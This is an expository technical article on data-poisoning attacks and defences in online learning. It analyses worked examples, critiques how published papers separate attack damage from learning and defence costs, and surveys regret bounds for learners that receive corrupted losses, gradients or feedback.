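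In the first task, each input is either 1 or −1, and the label is its sign. The model has a single weight and classifies everything correctly as long as that weight is positive. Ten clean examples raise the weight from 0 to 2.26. The most harmful example the attacker can then send is the input 1 with the label −1, which lowers the weight by 0.91, to 1.36. The model still classifies everything correctly, and the next ten clean examples raise the weight again. The attacker causes no errors after the first step, when the weight is zero and the model has seen no examples.

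An attacker who can choose where to place the poisoned examples can do more damage, but the proof limits how much. When the weight is zero or negative, a clean example raises it by at least 0.5 and a poisoned one lowers it by at most 0.5. The number of mistakes on clean examples therefore can't exceed the number of poisoned examples, apart from a possible extra mistake at the first step. An attacker can reach this limit by putting one poisoned example after each clean one from the beginning of the stream. With 1,000 clean examples and 100 poisoned ones, this would cause mistakes on about 100 of the clean examples, or 10%, whereas evenly spaced poison causes none.

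The second task has 10,000 features. Each clean input has a single non-zero entry, which is 1 or −1, and the label is again the sign of that entry. All 20,000 possible inputs are equally likely. A classifier with 10,000 positive weights labels every clean input correctly, but each clean example gives the learner information about only one of those weights.

A poisoned example can change all the weights at once. After ten clean examples, the learner will almost certainly have ten weights at 0.5 and 9,990 at zero. The attacker then sends an input with −0.01 in every position and the label +1. Its norm is 1, so it passes the filter. The update lowers every weight by about 0.005, which makes 9,990 of them negative. The learner will misclassify the next clean example with probability 99.9%. Ten more clean examples arrive before the attacker's next turn, but they can repair at most ten weights.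 The attacker can then concentrate on the few weights that are positive.

The lemma states that such an attacker can, with probability above 99%, make the learner misclassify at least half of the first million clean examples. The proof shows that there are at least 600,000 steps at which the learner has less than a 10% chance of being right. Over 600,000 such steps, the expected number of correct predictions is below 60,000. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of random outcomes is likely to differ from its expected value. It implies that the learner is extremely unlikely to make more than 100,000 correct predictions in those steps, so it almost certainly makes at least 500,000 mistakes.

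The paper does not give the second learner's error without an attack, but it is easy to derive. A feature's weight is zero until the learner has seen that feature, so the learner can misclassify the first example that contains it. That first clean example makes the weight positive, and later clean examples only raise it. The learner can therefore be wrong at most once per feature, or 10,000 times in total, which is an error of at most 1% over a million examples. Under attack, the learner's error is at least 50 percentage points above the perfect classifier's, so the attack causes at least 49 of those points.

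The same comparison would be very misleading with a shorter stream. Among 900 clean examples from this task, the learner would meet about 861 features for the first time. If a score of zero counts as a mistake, it would make about 861 mistakes without any attacker, an error of 96%. If it guessed at random when the score was zero, its error would be about half that. A researcher who compared the learner only with the perfect classifier might blame the attacker for the whole gap. The streams in the image and IMDB experiments also had 900 clean examples. Those tasks are far easier to learn, since one image provides information about many weights, but they raise the same question of how much of the gap existed before the attack.

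### What the offline line leaves unexplained

Wang and colleagues mark the offline optimal classifier's error with a dash-dot line in each fully-online plot. The captions list no curve for a run without an attack, so readers can't tell slow learning from attack damage.

It is also unclear what the line represents. The researchers don't explain whether they minimised the number of errors or the logistic loss, whether they fitted the classifier to the stream or to the whole training set, or which examples they used to score it. These choices matter more for some data sets than for others. The image tasks have 784 features and 900 clean examples in the stream, so a linear classifier can fit practically any labels, as in the earlier case. If the researchers fitted and scored the offline optimum on the stream, the line for these tasks should be at zero. If they fitted it to all 8,000 training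 images and scored it on new ones, it would probably make a few mistakes.

For IMDB, with 100 features, a classifier fitted to the 900 reviews in the stream would have a lower error on them than one fitted to all 10,000, so the gap between online and offline error would be wider. The choice of fitting data probably makes little difference for Breast Cancer, which has 360 clean examples and nine features.

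The formula for the error "rate", noted earlier, has no divisor, which causes a smaller problem of the same kind. Suppose a learner makes 90 mistakes in a stream with 900 clean and 100 poisoned examples. Its error is 10% if we divide by the number of clean examples and 9% if we divide by the length of the stream. If 200 of the 1,000 examples were poisoned, 80 mistakes on the 800 clean examples would be either 10% or 8%. Dividing by the full length would understate the damage more as the attack budget grew, and it would bring the learner's error closer to the offline line than it should be.

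None of this affects the ranking of the filters within a data set, so the finding that Slab beat the norm filter under these attacks is fairly reliable. The comparison between data sets is weaker because it depends on how quickly the learner would have learned each task without poisoning.

Few later studies seem to have plotted the same kind of baseline. Bose and Lessard (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, compute proven bounds on the impact of an attacker who watches the learner and adapts. Margiotta and colleagues also used logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, but they plotted its accuracy against the strength of the attack and compared its behaviour under attack with its own training on clean data, which is closer to a clean-run baseline than to an offline optimal classifier.

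Nwokoye and colleagues chose their best defended classifier using only the scores under the heaviest attack, in which the attacker flips every training label. They therefore judged Streaming Random Patches the most robust against label flipping, even though the defence had made this ensemble wrong most of the time without any attack.

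## Splitting the gap into learning cost, defence cost and attack damage

In the invented stream, the defended learner's error under attack was 15% and the offline optimum's was 3%, a gap of 12 percentage points. The clean run had an error of 9%, so the attack caused 6 of those points. To explain the other 6, a researcher needs to run the same learner on the clean stream with the defence switched off. Suppose this learner mispredicts 63 of the 900 clean examples, or 7%. The gap then splits into three parts:

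- The learning cost is 7 − 3 = 4 points, the extra error from predicting each example before seeing the rest.
- The defence cost is 9 − 7 = 2 points, the extra error the defence causes when nobody attacks.
- The attack damage is 15 − 9 = 6 points.

The 7 and the 9 each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so the parts always add up to the gap. The split takes four measurements, including two clean runs. Without the undefended clean run, a researcher knows only that the learning cost and the defence cost total 6 points. If the defended clean run is missing instead, the defence cost and the attack damage are known only as a sum of 8 points, and a reader may blame the attacker for errors that the filter caused.

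### Two routes to 12 points

Now suppose the researcher also attacks the undefended learner, which mispredicts 198 of the 900 clean examples, or 22%.

| | No attack | Under attack | Attack damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the defence | 7% | 22% | 15 points |
| With the defence | 9% | 15% | 6 points |
| Change due to the defence | +2 points | −7 points | |

This gives a second way to split the gap. Learning online adds 4 points, the attack on the undefended learner adds 15, and switching on the defence removes 7. The total is still 12 points, but the attack now accounts for 15 points instead of 6.

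The shares differ because the defence changes how much harm the attack can do. The defence prevents 9 of the 15 points of damage but adds 2 points of its own, for a net reduction of 7. If it instead added the same 2 points with or without an attack, the damage would be 15 points in both rows and the order would not matter.

Both damage figures are correct, but they are useful for different decisions. An operator with no defence stands to lose 15 points, and that figure helps in deciding whether the threat deserves attention. Once the defence is running, an attacker can still add 6 points of damage, and that figure helps in deciding whether the defence needs to be better. A researcher could average the two orders, which gives 10.5 points to the attack and −2.5 to the defence. These still add up to the correct total, but they don't describe a situation that any operator faces.

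The comparison is fair only if the attacker has the same budget in both rows and chooses the best examples for each. Examples built to harm an undefended learner may lie far outside the feasible set. If a researcher reuses them on the defended learner, the filter will discard most of them, and the saving will look larger than it would be against an attacker who knows the filter.

### Defence as insurance

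The defence costs 2 points when nobody attacks and saves 7 when someone does, much like an insurance policy. Suppose attackers target a share p of all streams like this one. The average error is then

9 + 6p with the defence, and 7 + 15p without it

in percent. The defence gives the lower average if p is above 2/9, or about 22%. More generally, it pays if the chance of an attack exceeds

defence cost / (defence cost + saving under attack)

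Here p is the chance that an attack happens, which is separate from the 10% of examples that the attacker controls during an attack. The formula also weights all errors equally. An operator who would find a week of 22% error ruinous might reasonably use the defence at a lower p.

The comparison with insurance comes from robust statistics, the study of methods that still work when some of the data are wrong. *Rejection of Outliers* (Anscombe, 1960) discusses rules for discarding a measurement that lies far from the others. Anscombe thought these rules were more like a householder's fire insurance than the significance tests statisticians had treated them as. The premium is the percentage by which the rule increases the variance of the estimate when all the readings are good, and the protection is the reduction in squared error when some are spurious.

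Anscombe calculated that, for a large sample with a known standard deviation, a rule with a 2% premium rejects readings more than 3.14 standard deviations from the mean. The rule discards about one good reading in 600 and works well against a reading that is wrong by 5.1 standard deviations or more. Halving the premium to 1% raises these limits only to 3.37 and 5.4, so the rule with the lower premium is nearly as good.

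A rule with a low premium can also give almost no protection. For three readings with an unknown standard deviation, Anscombe called the rule with a 2% premium "utterly useless and absurd". It rejects the highest or lowest reading only if that reading is over 82 times as far from the middle one as the other extreme is. A bad reading would have to be wrong by roughly 240 to 320 standard deviations before the rule was virtually certain to reject it.

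Anscombe wrote that a householder who knows that fires happen need not work out the exact risk if the insurance premium is moderate and the protection good. The filter in the invented stream raises the number of errors from 63 to 81 when the stream is clean. This 29% increase is more than moderate, so the filter's operator does need some idea of how likely an attack is.

That is hard to estimate because attackers, unlike fires, respond to the defence. Anscombe assumed that bad readings occur independently of each other and of the true values. But an attacker can coordinate the bad readings and keep each one below the threshold. Suppose 100 of 1,000 readings are false and all lie 3 standard deviations above the true mean. The rule with the 3.14 limit accepts all 100, and they shift the average by 0.3 standard deviations, more than nine times its usual sampling error.

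Attackers also choose when to insert poison. A filter may reduce error less when poison arrives while the model is still new than when it arrives at random positions. Attackers can also watch how the learner reacts and adapt. Bose and Lessard study such attackers and use their bounds on these attacks to tune the learner as well. If an adaptive attacker could push the defended learner's error from 15% to 21%, the defence's reduction in error under attack would fall to 1 percentage point, and the defence would lower expected error only if the chance of an attack were above two thirds.

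The attackers' response can also help the defence, because some will give up or pick an easier target. Suppose attackers target 50% of undefended streams but only 5% of defended ones. The average error is then 14.5% without the defence and 9.3% with it. The attack rate is only 5% because of the defence, and it would rise to 50% if the operator switched the defence off. An operator who overlooked this might conclude that the defence wasn't worth using, since 5% is well below the break-even rate of 2/9.

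### Which runs the papers report

Few papers on defences report enough runs for these calculations. The table below covers five papers, including two not mentioned earlier. *Influence Based Defense Against Data Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning* (Seetharaman, Malaviya and colleagues, 2021) adds a second stage to the Slab filter. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) studies image classifiers that learn one group of classes after another. Some papers measure the final model's accuracy instead of online error, but the split works the same way as long as every run uses the same measure.

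| Paper | Offline reference | Undefended, clean | Defended, clean | Defended, poisoned | Undefended, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, fully-online tests | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Seetharaman and colleagues | No | Synthetic data only | Synthetic data only | Yes | Plotted |
| Pawlak and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* | No | Plotted | No | Plotted | Plotted |
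| Nwokoye and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the five papers reports all four measurements that the split requires. The defended clean run is missing most often, and only Nwokoye and colleagues report it for real data.

#### The influence-based defence

The defence of Seetharaman and colleagues begins with the Slab filter. For each example that passes, it estimates the example's influence, which is how far the model's weights would move if that example counted slightly more in training:

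influence = −H⁻¹∇ℓ

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on the example and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes its curvature. If the influence is at least as large as the average of recent examples, the defence shifts the input in small steps to reduce it and then updates the model on the altered example. This also changes some clean examples, and the researchers acknowledge that it loses information.

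The tests of the defence covered six data sets, two attacks and several learning rates. The most impressive result was in telling handwritten 1s from 7s, with a learning-rate schedule that a software library labels "optimal". Under the Online attack with a 10% budget, the final model's accuracy was 58.4% with Slab alone and 92.2% with the second stage added, so the second stage appears to prevent a loss of about 34 points.

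The attack may have played no part in this difference. Each accuracy stays the same to four decimal places at budgets of 5%, 10% and 15%, which would be very odd if the poison were reaching the model. The researchers also note that this attack doesn't keep its examples inside the feasible set, so Slab let through few of them and sometimes none. Most likely, Slab removed all the poison here and both models learned from clean data. The second stage would then have made up for a poor learning rate. With a constant rate of 0.01, Slab alone reached 98.8% against the same attack. Running the same defences on clean data would have shown whether this explanation is right.

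The evidence is better for the other attack, Simplistic, which keeps its examples inside the feasible set. With the "optimal" schedule, Slab's accuracy on the same digits fell from 76.6% to 66.4% and then 62.0% as the budget rose from 5% to 10% and then 15%, so the poison was clearly getting past Slab. At 10%, the second stage raised accuracy by 11 points, to 77.5%. But on a data set of banknotes, with a constant rate of 0.09, it lowered accuracy from 76.4% to 58.0%.

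The only test without an attacker used 100 synthetic training points. The classifier's accuracy on them was 76% with no defence, 68% after Slab and 66% after both stages, so the full defence lowered accuracy by 10 points. The drop on the six real data sets is unknown. It probably varies a lot, because Slab kept 98% of the clean examples in one and only 43% in another.

#### Detection without a defended run

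Pawlak and colleagues trained a network on photographs in 100 classes, divided into six tasks. An attacker who could alter only the fourth task blurred all its images. Accuracy was 68.1% with offline training on all the classes at once, 48.8% when the network learned the tasks in sequence without the attack, and 39.1% when it did so with the attack. The attacked network was therefore 29 percentage points less accurate than the one trained offline. Learning in sequence accounted for 19.3 of those points and the attack for 9.7.

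Their defence saves the network before each task and measures how much its internal activations change during training. If the change exceeds a threshold taken from an early clean task, the defence restores the saved network and skips the task. With one threshold, it caught 80% of the blurring attacks. When the attacker blurred only half of the classes in the task, it caught 60% of the attacks and raised a false alarm on 2.2% of clean tasks. The researchers report how well the detector works but not the network's accuracy with the defence on.

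Good detection may not make the network more accurate, because the network never learns the ten classes in a task that the defence skips. In the clean run, accuracy on the fourth task was 61.7%, and each task counts for a sixth of the average. If the network scored zero on that task and matched the clean run on the others, its average would be 48.8 − 61.7/6 = 38.5%, slightly below the 39.1% it reached under attack with no defence. It would probably do somewhat better on the other tasks, since it would have fewer classes to tell apart, so skipping may still be worthwhile. But even a perfect detector might recover very little accuracy, and only a defended run would show how much.

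#### What a false alarm costs

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) has a similar defence, which discards the updates from the last two tasks whenever it detects an attack. In an experiment on the same 100 classes of photographs, the attacker poisoned 10 of 100 tasks, and the defended model's accuracy stayed close to that of an undefended model that wasn't attacked. The defence cost and the attack damage therefore add up to almost zero, so both were small unless one was negative. The experiment didn't include a defended run without an attack, so it doesn't show how often the detector would discard good tasks if nobody attacked.

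The mathematical part of the paper does deal with false alarms. It considers linear regression with the same true model in every task and an attacker who changes only the labels. The bound on the final model's squared error has one term for ordinary noise and another for the attack. The attack term grows in proportion to

K² / (εT)

where K is the number of poisoned tasks, T is the total number of tasks, and ε is the permitted chance of any false alarm during a clean run. If the operator lowers ε from 10% to 5%, the threshold becomes looser and the attack term doubles. This is the insurance trade-off again, because a lower premium buys less protection.

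#### A defence that pays half the time

We can use the figures from Nwokoye and colleagues to calculate how likely an attack must be for their defence to be worthwhile. For the Streaming Random Patches ensemble, the defence cost was 82.4 points, and the defended classifier was wrong on most clean data. When the attacker flipped every label, the defence reduced the error from 94.5% to 9.4%, a saving of 85.1 points. The defence would therefore be worthwhile only if attackers flipped every label in more than 49% of streams. When they flipped 40% of the labels, the defended classifier did 13.3 points worse than the undefended one, so the defence would not be worthwhile however common that attack was.

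The way the defence works may explain this pattern. After any poisoning, it creates extra training examples by flipping labels, as the attacker does. If there are two classes, flipping a label twice restores the original. The classifier seems to have learned mainly from these extra examples, whose labels would be mostly wrong on a clean stream but mostly correct when the attacker had already flipped every label.

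### When filtering helps without an attack

The defence cost can be negative, because a filter can reduce errors even when nobody attacks. Ordinary streams contain mislabelled messages and faulty readings, and a learner may do better without them. If the defended clean run in the invented stream had an error of 6% instead of 9%, the split would be 4 − 1 + 9 = 12. The operator should then use the filter however unlikely an attack is, because it lowers the error with or without one. The measured attack damage would rise from 6 points to 9, although the learner's error under attack would still be 15%.

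There is weak evidence that defence costs can be negative. When Nwokoye and colleagues used random noise instead of flipped labels, their defence lowered the clean error of one ensemble, Leveraging Bagging, from 10.6% to 5.2%. This is only slightly better than the 5.8% error from always predicting the most common class. Another ensemble's clean error fell from 5.8% to 5.4%. That drop is too small to mean much, because Leveraging Bagging's error also differs by 0.4 points between the label-flipping and noise experiments even when both the attack and the defence are off. The researchers leave repeated runs to future work.

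Wang and colleagues found that moderate filters usually beat looser ones, but all their fully-online streams contained poison, so this result doesn't settle the question either.

Even a real improvement may have little to do with removing bad data. A filter that discards examples makes the learner update less often, and one that shrinks extreme inputs makes the updates smaller. If the learning rate is too high, either change can help, but so would lowering the rate. Researchers should therefore tune the undefended learner before they measure the defence cost. Suppose tuning lowers the undefended clean error in the last example from 7% to 5%, while the best defended learner stays at 6%. The split becomes 2 + 1 + 9 = 12, with the defence cost rising from −1 to 1 percentage point.

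## Regret: the same comparison in theory

Regret is calculated with the same subtraction as the comparison with the offline optimal classifier, but uses total losses instead of error rates. An experiment covers only a few streams and attacks, whereas a regret bound limits a learner's losses for every stream and attack that meets its stated conditions.

### Learning from experts

The simplest setting is prediction with expert advice. There are N experts, which can be any fixed prediction rules, such as 16 spam filters with different settings. In each round t, the learner chooses a probability p(t,i) of following expert i. It then sees every expert's loss ℓ(t,i), a number between 0 and 1, and its own loss is the average of these losses, weighted by the probabilities. Over T rounds,

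regret = Σ p(t)·ℓ(t) − the smallest of the experts' total losses

If the experts are the classifiers in a class H and each wrong prediction has a loss of 1, the best expert is the offline optimal classifier. The 12-point gap in the invented stream is then a regret of 108 errors. The basic version of regret keeps the comparator fixed, but some versions let it change during the stream.

A standard algorithm, called Hedge or multiplicative weights, gives each expert a weight of exp(−η × its total loss so far) and scales the weights so they add up to 1. If η is 0.5 and two experts have total losses of 10 and 14, the first gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of the second, so the learner follows the first 88% of the time.

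How low regret can be depends on where the losses come from. If an adversary chooses all of them, no algorithm can guarantee regret of a lower order than √(T log N), where log is the natural logarithm. If the losses are instead independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the best expert's average loss is at least Δ lower than any other expert's, regret of order log N/Δ is possible, however long the stream. With 16 experts, a Δ of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the two formulas give 166.5 and 27.7. For random losses, theorists usually replace each loss with its average value, which removes luck from the comparison. The result, called pseudo-regret, can't be negative.

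### The corruption level and the 2C rule

Poisoning falls between these two cases, because most losses are honest and an attacker changes the rest. Let ℓ be the true losses and ℓ̃ the corrupted losses that the learner sees. The corruption level is

C = Σ (largest change |ℓ̃(t,i) − ℓ(t,i)| to any expert's loss in round t), summed over all t

Flipping a label swaps the losses of right and wrong predictions, so it adds 1 to C. Flipping 100 labels therefore adds 100, as does shifting losses by 0.1 in each of 1,000 rounds. The definition doesn't cover inserted examples separately, but we can treat each one as replacing an honest example, so it adds at most 1.

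The regret of a poisoned run can use either set of losses. To see how far apart the two results can be, we keep the learner's choices fixed and change only the scoring:

1. In each round, the learner's loss is a weighted average of the experts' losses, so it moves by no more than the largest change to any of them. Over the stream, the learner's total moves by at most C.
2. Each expert's total also moves by at most C, so the smallest total moves by at most C.

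Regret is the difference between these totals, so it changes by at most 2C. With 10,000 rounds and C = 100, the change is at most 200, or 2 percentage points of error.

This limit can be reached. Suppose that for 100 rounds the learner follows expert A, whose true loss is 1 in each round, while expert B's is 0. The attacker swaps the two losses. Over those rounds, the learner's true regret against B is 100, and its corrupted regret is −100. If B has the lowest total loss over the whole stream under both the true and the corrupted losses, the two regrets differ by exactly 200.

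The 2C rule doesn't limit the damage from an attack, because it compares two scorings of one run and damage is the difference between two runs. 100 false labels can change a learner's predictions for thousands of rounds.

### From a bound to the damage

Most regret bounds for corrupted losses have one term that remains when C = 0 and another that grows with C. These terms do not necessarily equal the regret from learning alone and the most damage an attack can do, respectively.

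This is roughly right when the bound uses true losses. The poisoned and clean runs then have the same comparator, so subtracting one regret from the other gives exactly the attack damage. But subtracting one upper bound from the other doesn't give an upper bound on the damage. Suppose a theorem guarantees regret of at most 30 without an attack and at most 130 with one. If the learner's clean regret is actually 10, the attack could add 120 without contradicting the theorem. The part of the bound that grows with the attack, here 100, limits the damage only when the clean regret is as large as 30. Otherwise the safe limit is the whole 130.

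When a regret bound uses corrupted losses, the attack can also change the comparator. We then have to add 2C to the bound before we can conclude anything about damage.

### Bounds for corrupted experts

*Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* measures regret on the true losses and proves a bound of order

log N/Δ + C

for Hedge with a learning rate that shrinks as 1/√t. The true losses are random, as above. The attacker sees them, and the learner's past choices, before deciding what to change. The learner knows neither Δ nor C, and the bound doesn't grow with the length of the stream.

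The proof is easiest to follow when the learner is given Δ and uses a fixed η. Let R be the expected regret on the true losses.

1. A standard theorem limits the regret on the corrupted losses to log N/η + ηS. Here S adds up the learner's weight on each expert, multiplied by the squared difference between that expert's corrupted loss and the best expert's.
2. The squared difference is at most 1, and it is zero for the best expert, so S is at most the total weight on the other experts. Each unit of that weight costs the learner at least Δ in true regret. This means S is at most R/Δ on average, whatever the attacker does.
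3. Moving from corrupted to true losses adds at most 2C.

Together these give R ≤ log N/η + ηR/Δ + 2C. With η = Δ/2, the middle term is R/2, and rearranging gives R ≤ 4 log N/Δ + 4C. For 16 experts, a lead of Δ = 0.1 and C = 100, the bound is 111 + 400 = 511, or about 5% of 10,000 rounds.

No algorithm can guarantee true regret that grows more slowly than C. Suppose one of two experts is always right and the other always wrong, and for the first C rounds the attacker shows a loss of zero for both. The learner cannot tell them apart during those rounds. If the good expert was chosen at random, the learner's expected true regret over those rounds is at least C/2, while its corrupted regret is zero.

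Ito measures regret on the corrupted losses and gets a bound of order

log N/Δ + √(C log N/Δ)

which no algorithm can improve by more than a constant factor, except when √(T log N) is smaller. With the same numbers as before, and ignoring constants, this is 27.7 + 52.7, or about 80. The formula for a fully adversarial stream gives about 166. The formula for true losses gives 27.7 + 100, or about 128, but that doesn't make Ito's 80 a stronger guarantee against damage. Converting it to true losses could add 200.

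The square root comes from the attack in Ito's proof of the lower bound. The attacker shrinks the best expert's apparent lead from Δ to √(Δ log N/C) for the first C/Δ rounds. In our example, the lead falls from 0.1 to 0.053 for 1,000 rounds, which uses 47 of the attacker's 100 units. Telling the experts apart at the smaller lead takes about 1,000 rounds. A learner that follows a wrong expert throughout has regret of about 53 on the corrupted losses, which accounts for the square root in one bound, and 100 on the true losses, which accounts for the C in the other.

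Ito's upper bound requires only that regret be at least Δ times the total weight on the wrong experts, minus C, so the losses need not be random. *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (2026) uses a condition of the same form for losses that can occasionally be very large.

#### The constants matter

These formulas leave out constant factors, which can be large. With the constants that Ito proves for Hedge, the bound of 80 becomes about 3,330. The same algorithm has a guarantee of √(2T log N) + log N/8, which is 236 for 10,000 rounds and holds for any amount of corruption. The bound that depends on C is lower than this guarantee only for streams longer than about 2 million rounds. A version of Hedge that adapts its learning rate to the losses has smaller constants and a bound of about 671, which is still above 236.

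The bound on true losses has the same problem. When the learner doesn't know Δ, the constants in the proof give a bound of about 51,600, although a learner can't lose more than 10,000 in 10,000 rounds. Adding 2C = 200 to the 236 gives a tighter bound of 436 on true regret. The formulas without constants show how damage grows with the budget, but predicting an error rate also requires the constants.

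#### Two algorithms that differ only under attack

Hedge with a shrinking learning rate has two versions. The follow-the-regularised-leader version multiplies every past loss by the current learning rate. The online-mirror-descent version multiplies each loss by the learning rate at the time it arrived, so early losses keep a larger influence. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* proves that both have regret close to the optimal order when nobody attacks. Under attack, the mirror-descent version's regret can be of order C/Δ instead of C.

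An example with two experts shows why. The better expert leads by an average of 0.1 per round, and an attacker shows the worst possible losses for it in the first 100 rounds. In the first version, the worse expert is then 100 units ahead. Each honest round reduces that by 0.1 on average, so the learner recovers after about 1,000 honest rounds, with a true regret of roughly 110. In the mirror-descent version with a learning rate of 1/√t, the poisoned rounds have a total influence of 18.6. Later rounds have so little influence that the learner recovers only at about round 10,600. In a stream of 10,000 rounds, it never recovers, and its true regret is roughly 1,000.

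In the paper's simulations, the more robust version did slightly worse than the mirror-descent version without corruption and much better with it. The logistic regression classifiers described earlier also keep each update at its original size. This fits Wang and Chaudhuri's finding that, when the learning rate shrinks quickly, poison works best at the beginning of the stream.

### Classifiers whose weights have no limit

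Choosing among 16 experts is simpler than fitting a classifier whose weights can take any value. Zhang and Cutkosky (2025), in *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization*, study the second problem for learners that receive corrupted gradients. They measure regret on the true gradients, against any fixed weight vector u, and prove a bound of

‖u‖G(√T + k)

up to logarithmic factors, where ‖u‖ is the length of u and G is an upper limit on the length of a true gradient. The corruption measure k can be the number of corrupted rounds, or the total size of the changes divided by G. In 10,000 rounds, √T is 100, so up to about 100 corrupted gradients leave the order of the bound unchanged. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do much better against every u.

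If a learner's weights must stay in a region of diameter D, changing k gradients by at most G each adds at most kGD to its regret, even if the learner ignores the possibility of corruption. If the weights are unrestricted, the damage can be far greater. Learners that must be able to reach distant weights quickly often let their weights grow exponentially, and a few wrong gradients can set off this growth. In one simulation, the best weight was 1 and the attacker reversed 20 of 400 gradients, from round 300 to round 319. The weight of a standard unprotected learner moved rapidly away from 1, and its regret became very high.

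The robust algorithm shortens any gradient longer than G and adds a penalty for large weights, to offset what the attacker can gain by making the weights grow. It takes G and an upper limit on k as inputs. If G is unknown, the bound has an extra term of order (‖u‖² + G²)k, and it is unclear whether a better algorithm could avoid this. For logistic regression, a gradient is never longer than the input, so a limit on the length of clean inputs can serve as G.

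When u is zero, the bound reduces to a small constant that doesn't grow with k. A learner that starts with all its weights at zero will therefore never do much worse than its frozen starting model, however many gradients the attacker changes. But the frozen model can't tell the classes apart, so the guarantee is weak for a classifier.

These bounds also apply to loss rather than to the number of errors. With logistic loss, each mistake adds at least log 2, or about 0.69, to the total. If the comparator's total loss is 100 and the regret is 50, the learner's total loss is 150, so it made at most 216 mistakes. The comparator might have made only 27.

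### When the poison is a bad example to follow

In online inverse optimisation, a learner watches someone choose among options, works out what that person values, and recommends an option next time. A trainee doctor who watches a senior doctor's decisions faces this kind of problem. Poison here means choices that don't reflect the person's real priorities.

Regret depends on which choices serve as the comparator. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) compares two definitions. One measures the learner against the choices it saw, including the corrupted ones, and the other against the choices that would have been best. Both score every choice by the person's true values, so the learner's total is the same under both and only the comparator's total changes, by at most a constant in each of the C corrupted rounds. If no round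 is worth more than 1, the two regrets therefore differ by at most C instead of 2C. The paper uses the first definition, but its bound has the same order under either.

That bound is of order (C + 1) d log d, where d is the number of hidden values, such as the worth of each item. It applies to a class of choice problems that includes picking a fixed number of items from a list. The learner keeps a record of which items must be worth more than which others. If the record contains a contradiction, such as item 2 being worth more than item 3 and item 3 more than item 2, at least one choice was corrupted, so the learner discards the record and starts again. Each restart requires at least one new corrupted choice, so there are at most C restarts. The learner doesn't need C as an input.

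Starting again adds a lot of regret, because a single corrupted choice can make the learner discard everything it has learned from uncorrupted ones. With ten items and 100 corrupted choices, the formula gives about 2,330, ignoring constants, compared with 23 when there is no corruption.

*Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) avoids this multiplication. It turns the task into a search for a hidden point, where each piece of feedback gives a direction towards it. It counts losses only in rounds with honest feedback, much as online error leaves out poisoned examples, and proves that they total at most 14dR + 6C. Here R is the farthest the hidden point can be from the origin, and C is the total size of the violations by dishonest feedback. With d = 10, R = 1 and C = 100, the limit is 740.

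In exchange, the learner must know an upper limit on C in advance, because its steps shrink so fast that its estimate can travel only a limited total distance. An attacker who exceeds the assumed budget may push the estimate too far away for the remaining steps to bring it back. The learner's losses will then grow in proportion to the length of the stream, even if all later feedback is honest. With a somewhat smaller step size, the algorithm can absorb corruption of order dR without knowing C, but no choice of step sizes removes the problem completely.

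### When the learner sees only its own result

A spam filter gets a label to learn from regardless of what it predicted, but an advertising system learns only whether people clicked on the advertisement it showed. Problems with this limited feedback are called bandit problems, and they are easier to poison.

Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, consider a learner with K possible actions, each described by d features. An attacker sees which action the learner took and then changes the reward it observes. The regret is on the clean rewards, the learner knows C, and the bound is

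√(dT log K) + dC

up to logarithmic factors. A lower bound from earlier work shows that the dC is unavoidable. With ten features, 16 actions, 10,000 rounds and C = 100, the formula gives 527 for learning and 1,000 for the attack. In the expert problem, the same amount of corruption contributed only 100.

Rare actions give an attacker more influence over a bandit algorithm. To keep its reward estimates unbiased, the algorithm usually divides each observed reward by the probability of the action it took. If that probability is 1%, changing the observed reward by 1 can shift the estimate by 100. An attacker can therefore do nothing for most of the stream and save its budget for rare actions. Di and Gu's algorithm uses a different estimate, so the attacker gains nothing by waiting for them.

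When feedback is limited, not knowing C can also increase regret. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) proves this for a seller who wants a guarantee that holds with high probability. Suppose the most a buyer will pay is either 0.5 or 1. The seller can find out which only by asking for more than 0.5, and each refusal loses a sale worth 0.5. To have low regret when the limit is 0.5, the seller must therefore rarely ask for more. If the limit is actually 1, an attacker can fake a refusal on those few occasions, and the seller will keep accepting 0.5.

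The table gives the part of each bound that grows with the attack. It omits constants and logarithmic factors, except those that come from N or d.

| Work | What scores the regret | Growth with the attack | Does the learner need to know the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* | True losses | C | No |
| Ito | Corrupted losses | √(C log N/Δ) | No |
| Zhang and Cutkosky | True gradients | ‖u‖Gk | An upper limit |
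| Oki and Sakaue | True values, against the choices seen | C d log d | No |
| Cai and colleagues | True values, in honest rounds only | C | An upper limit |
| Di and Gu | Clean rewards | dC | Yes |

### No regret and nine points of damage

A learner can have no regret on the corrupted losses and still do badly on clean examples. Suppose filter A misclassifies 500 of 10,000 messages, filter B misclassifies 1,400, and they have no errors in common. An attacker flips the labels of 1,000 messages that B got wrong. On the corrupted labels, A has 1,500 errors and B has 400.

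A learner that always follows B has zero regret on the poisoned labels. On the true labels, its error is 14%, against 5% for A, so its true regret is 900. Measuring regret against the best classifier for the poisoned stream misses this damage. The 2C rule still holds, but with C = 1,000 it allows the two regrets to differ by up to 2,000.

Much of the classical theory of online classification scores learners on the labels they see, so it has this weakness. *Robust Online Classification* (2023) instead requires the learner to predict the true labels after training on noisy ones, but it assumes that the noise is partly random. Some such restriction is necessary, because an attacker who could change every label would leave no information about the true ones.

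### What a bound cannot measure

A regret bound is the same for every attack with the same C. One attacker might use 100 units to make a bad expert look even worse, which does almost no damage if the learner was already ignoring that expert. Another might use 100 units to hide the best expert, which does a lot of damage. The bound is a kind of certificate that limits the worst case, so a researcher who wants to know the damage in a particular run still has to compare that run with a clean one.

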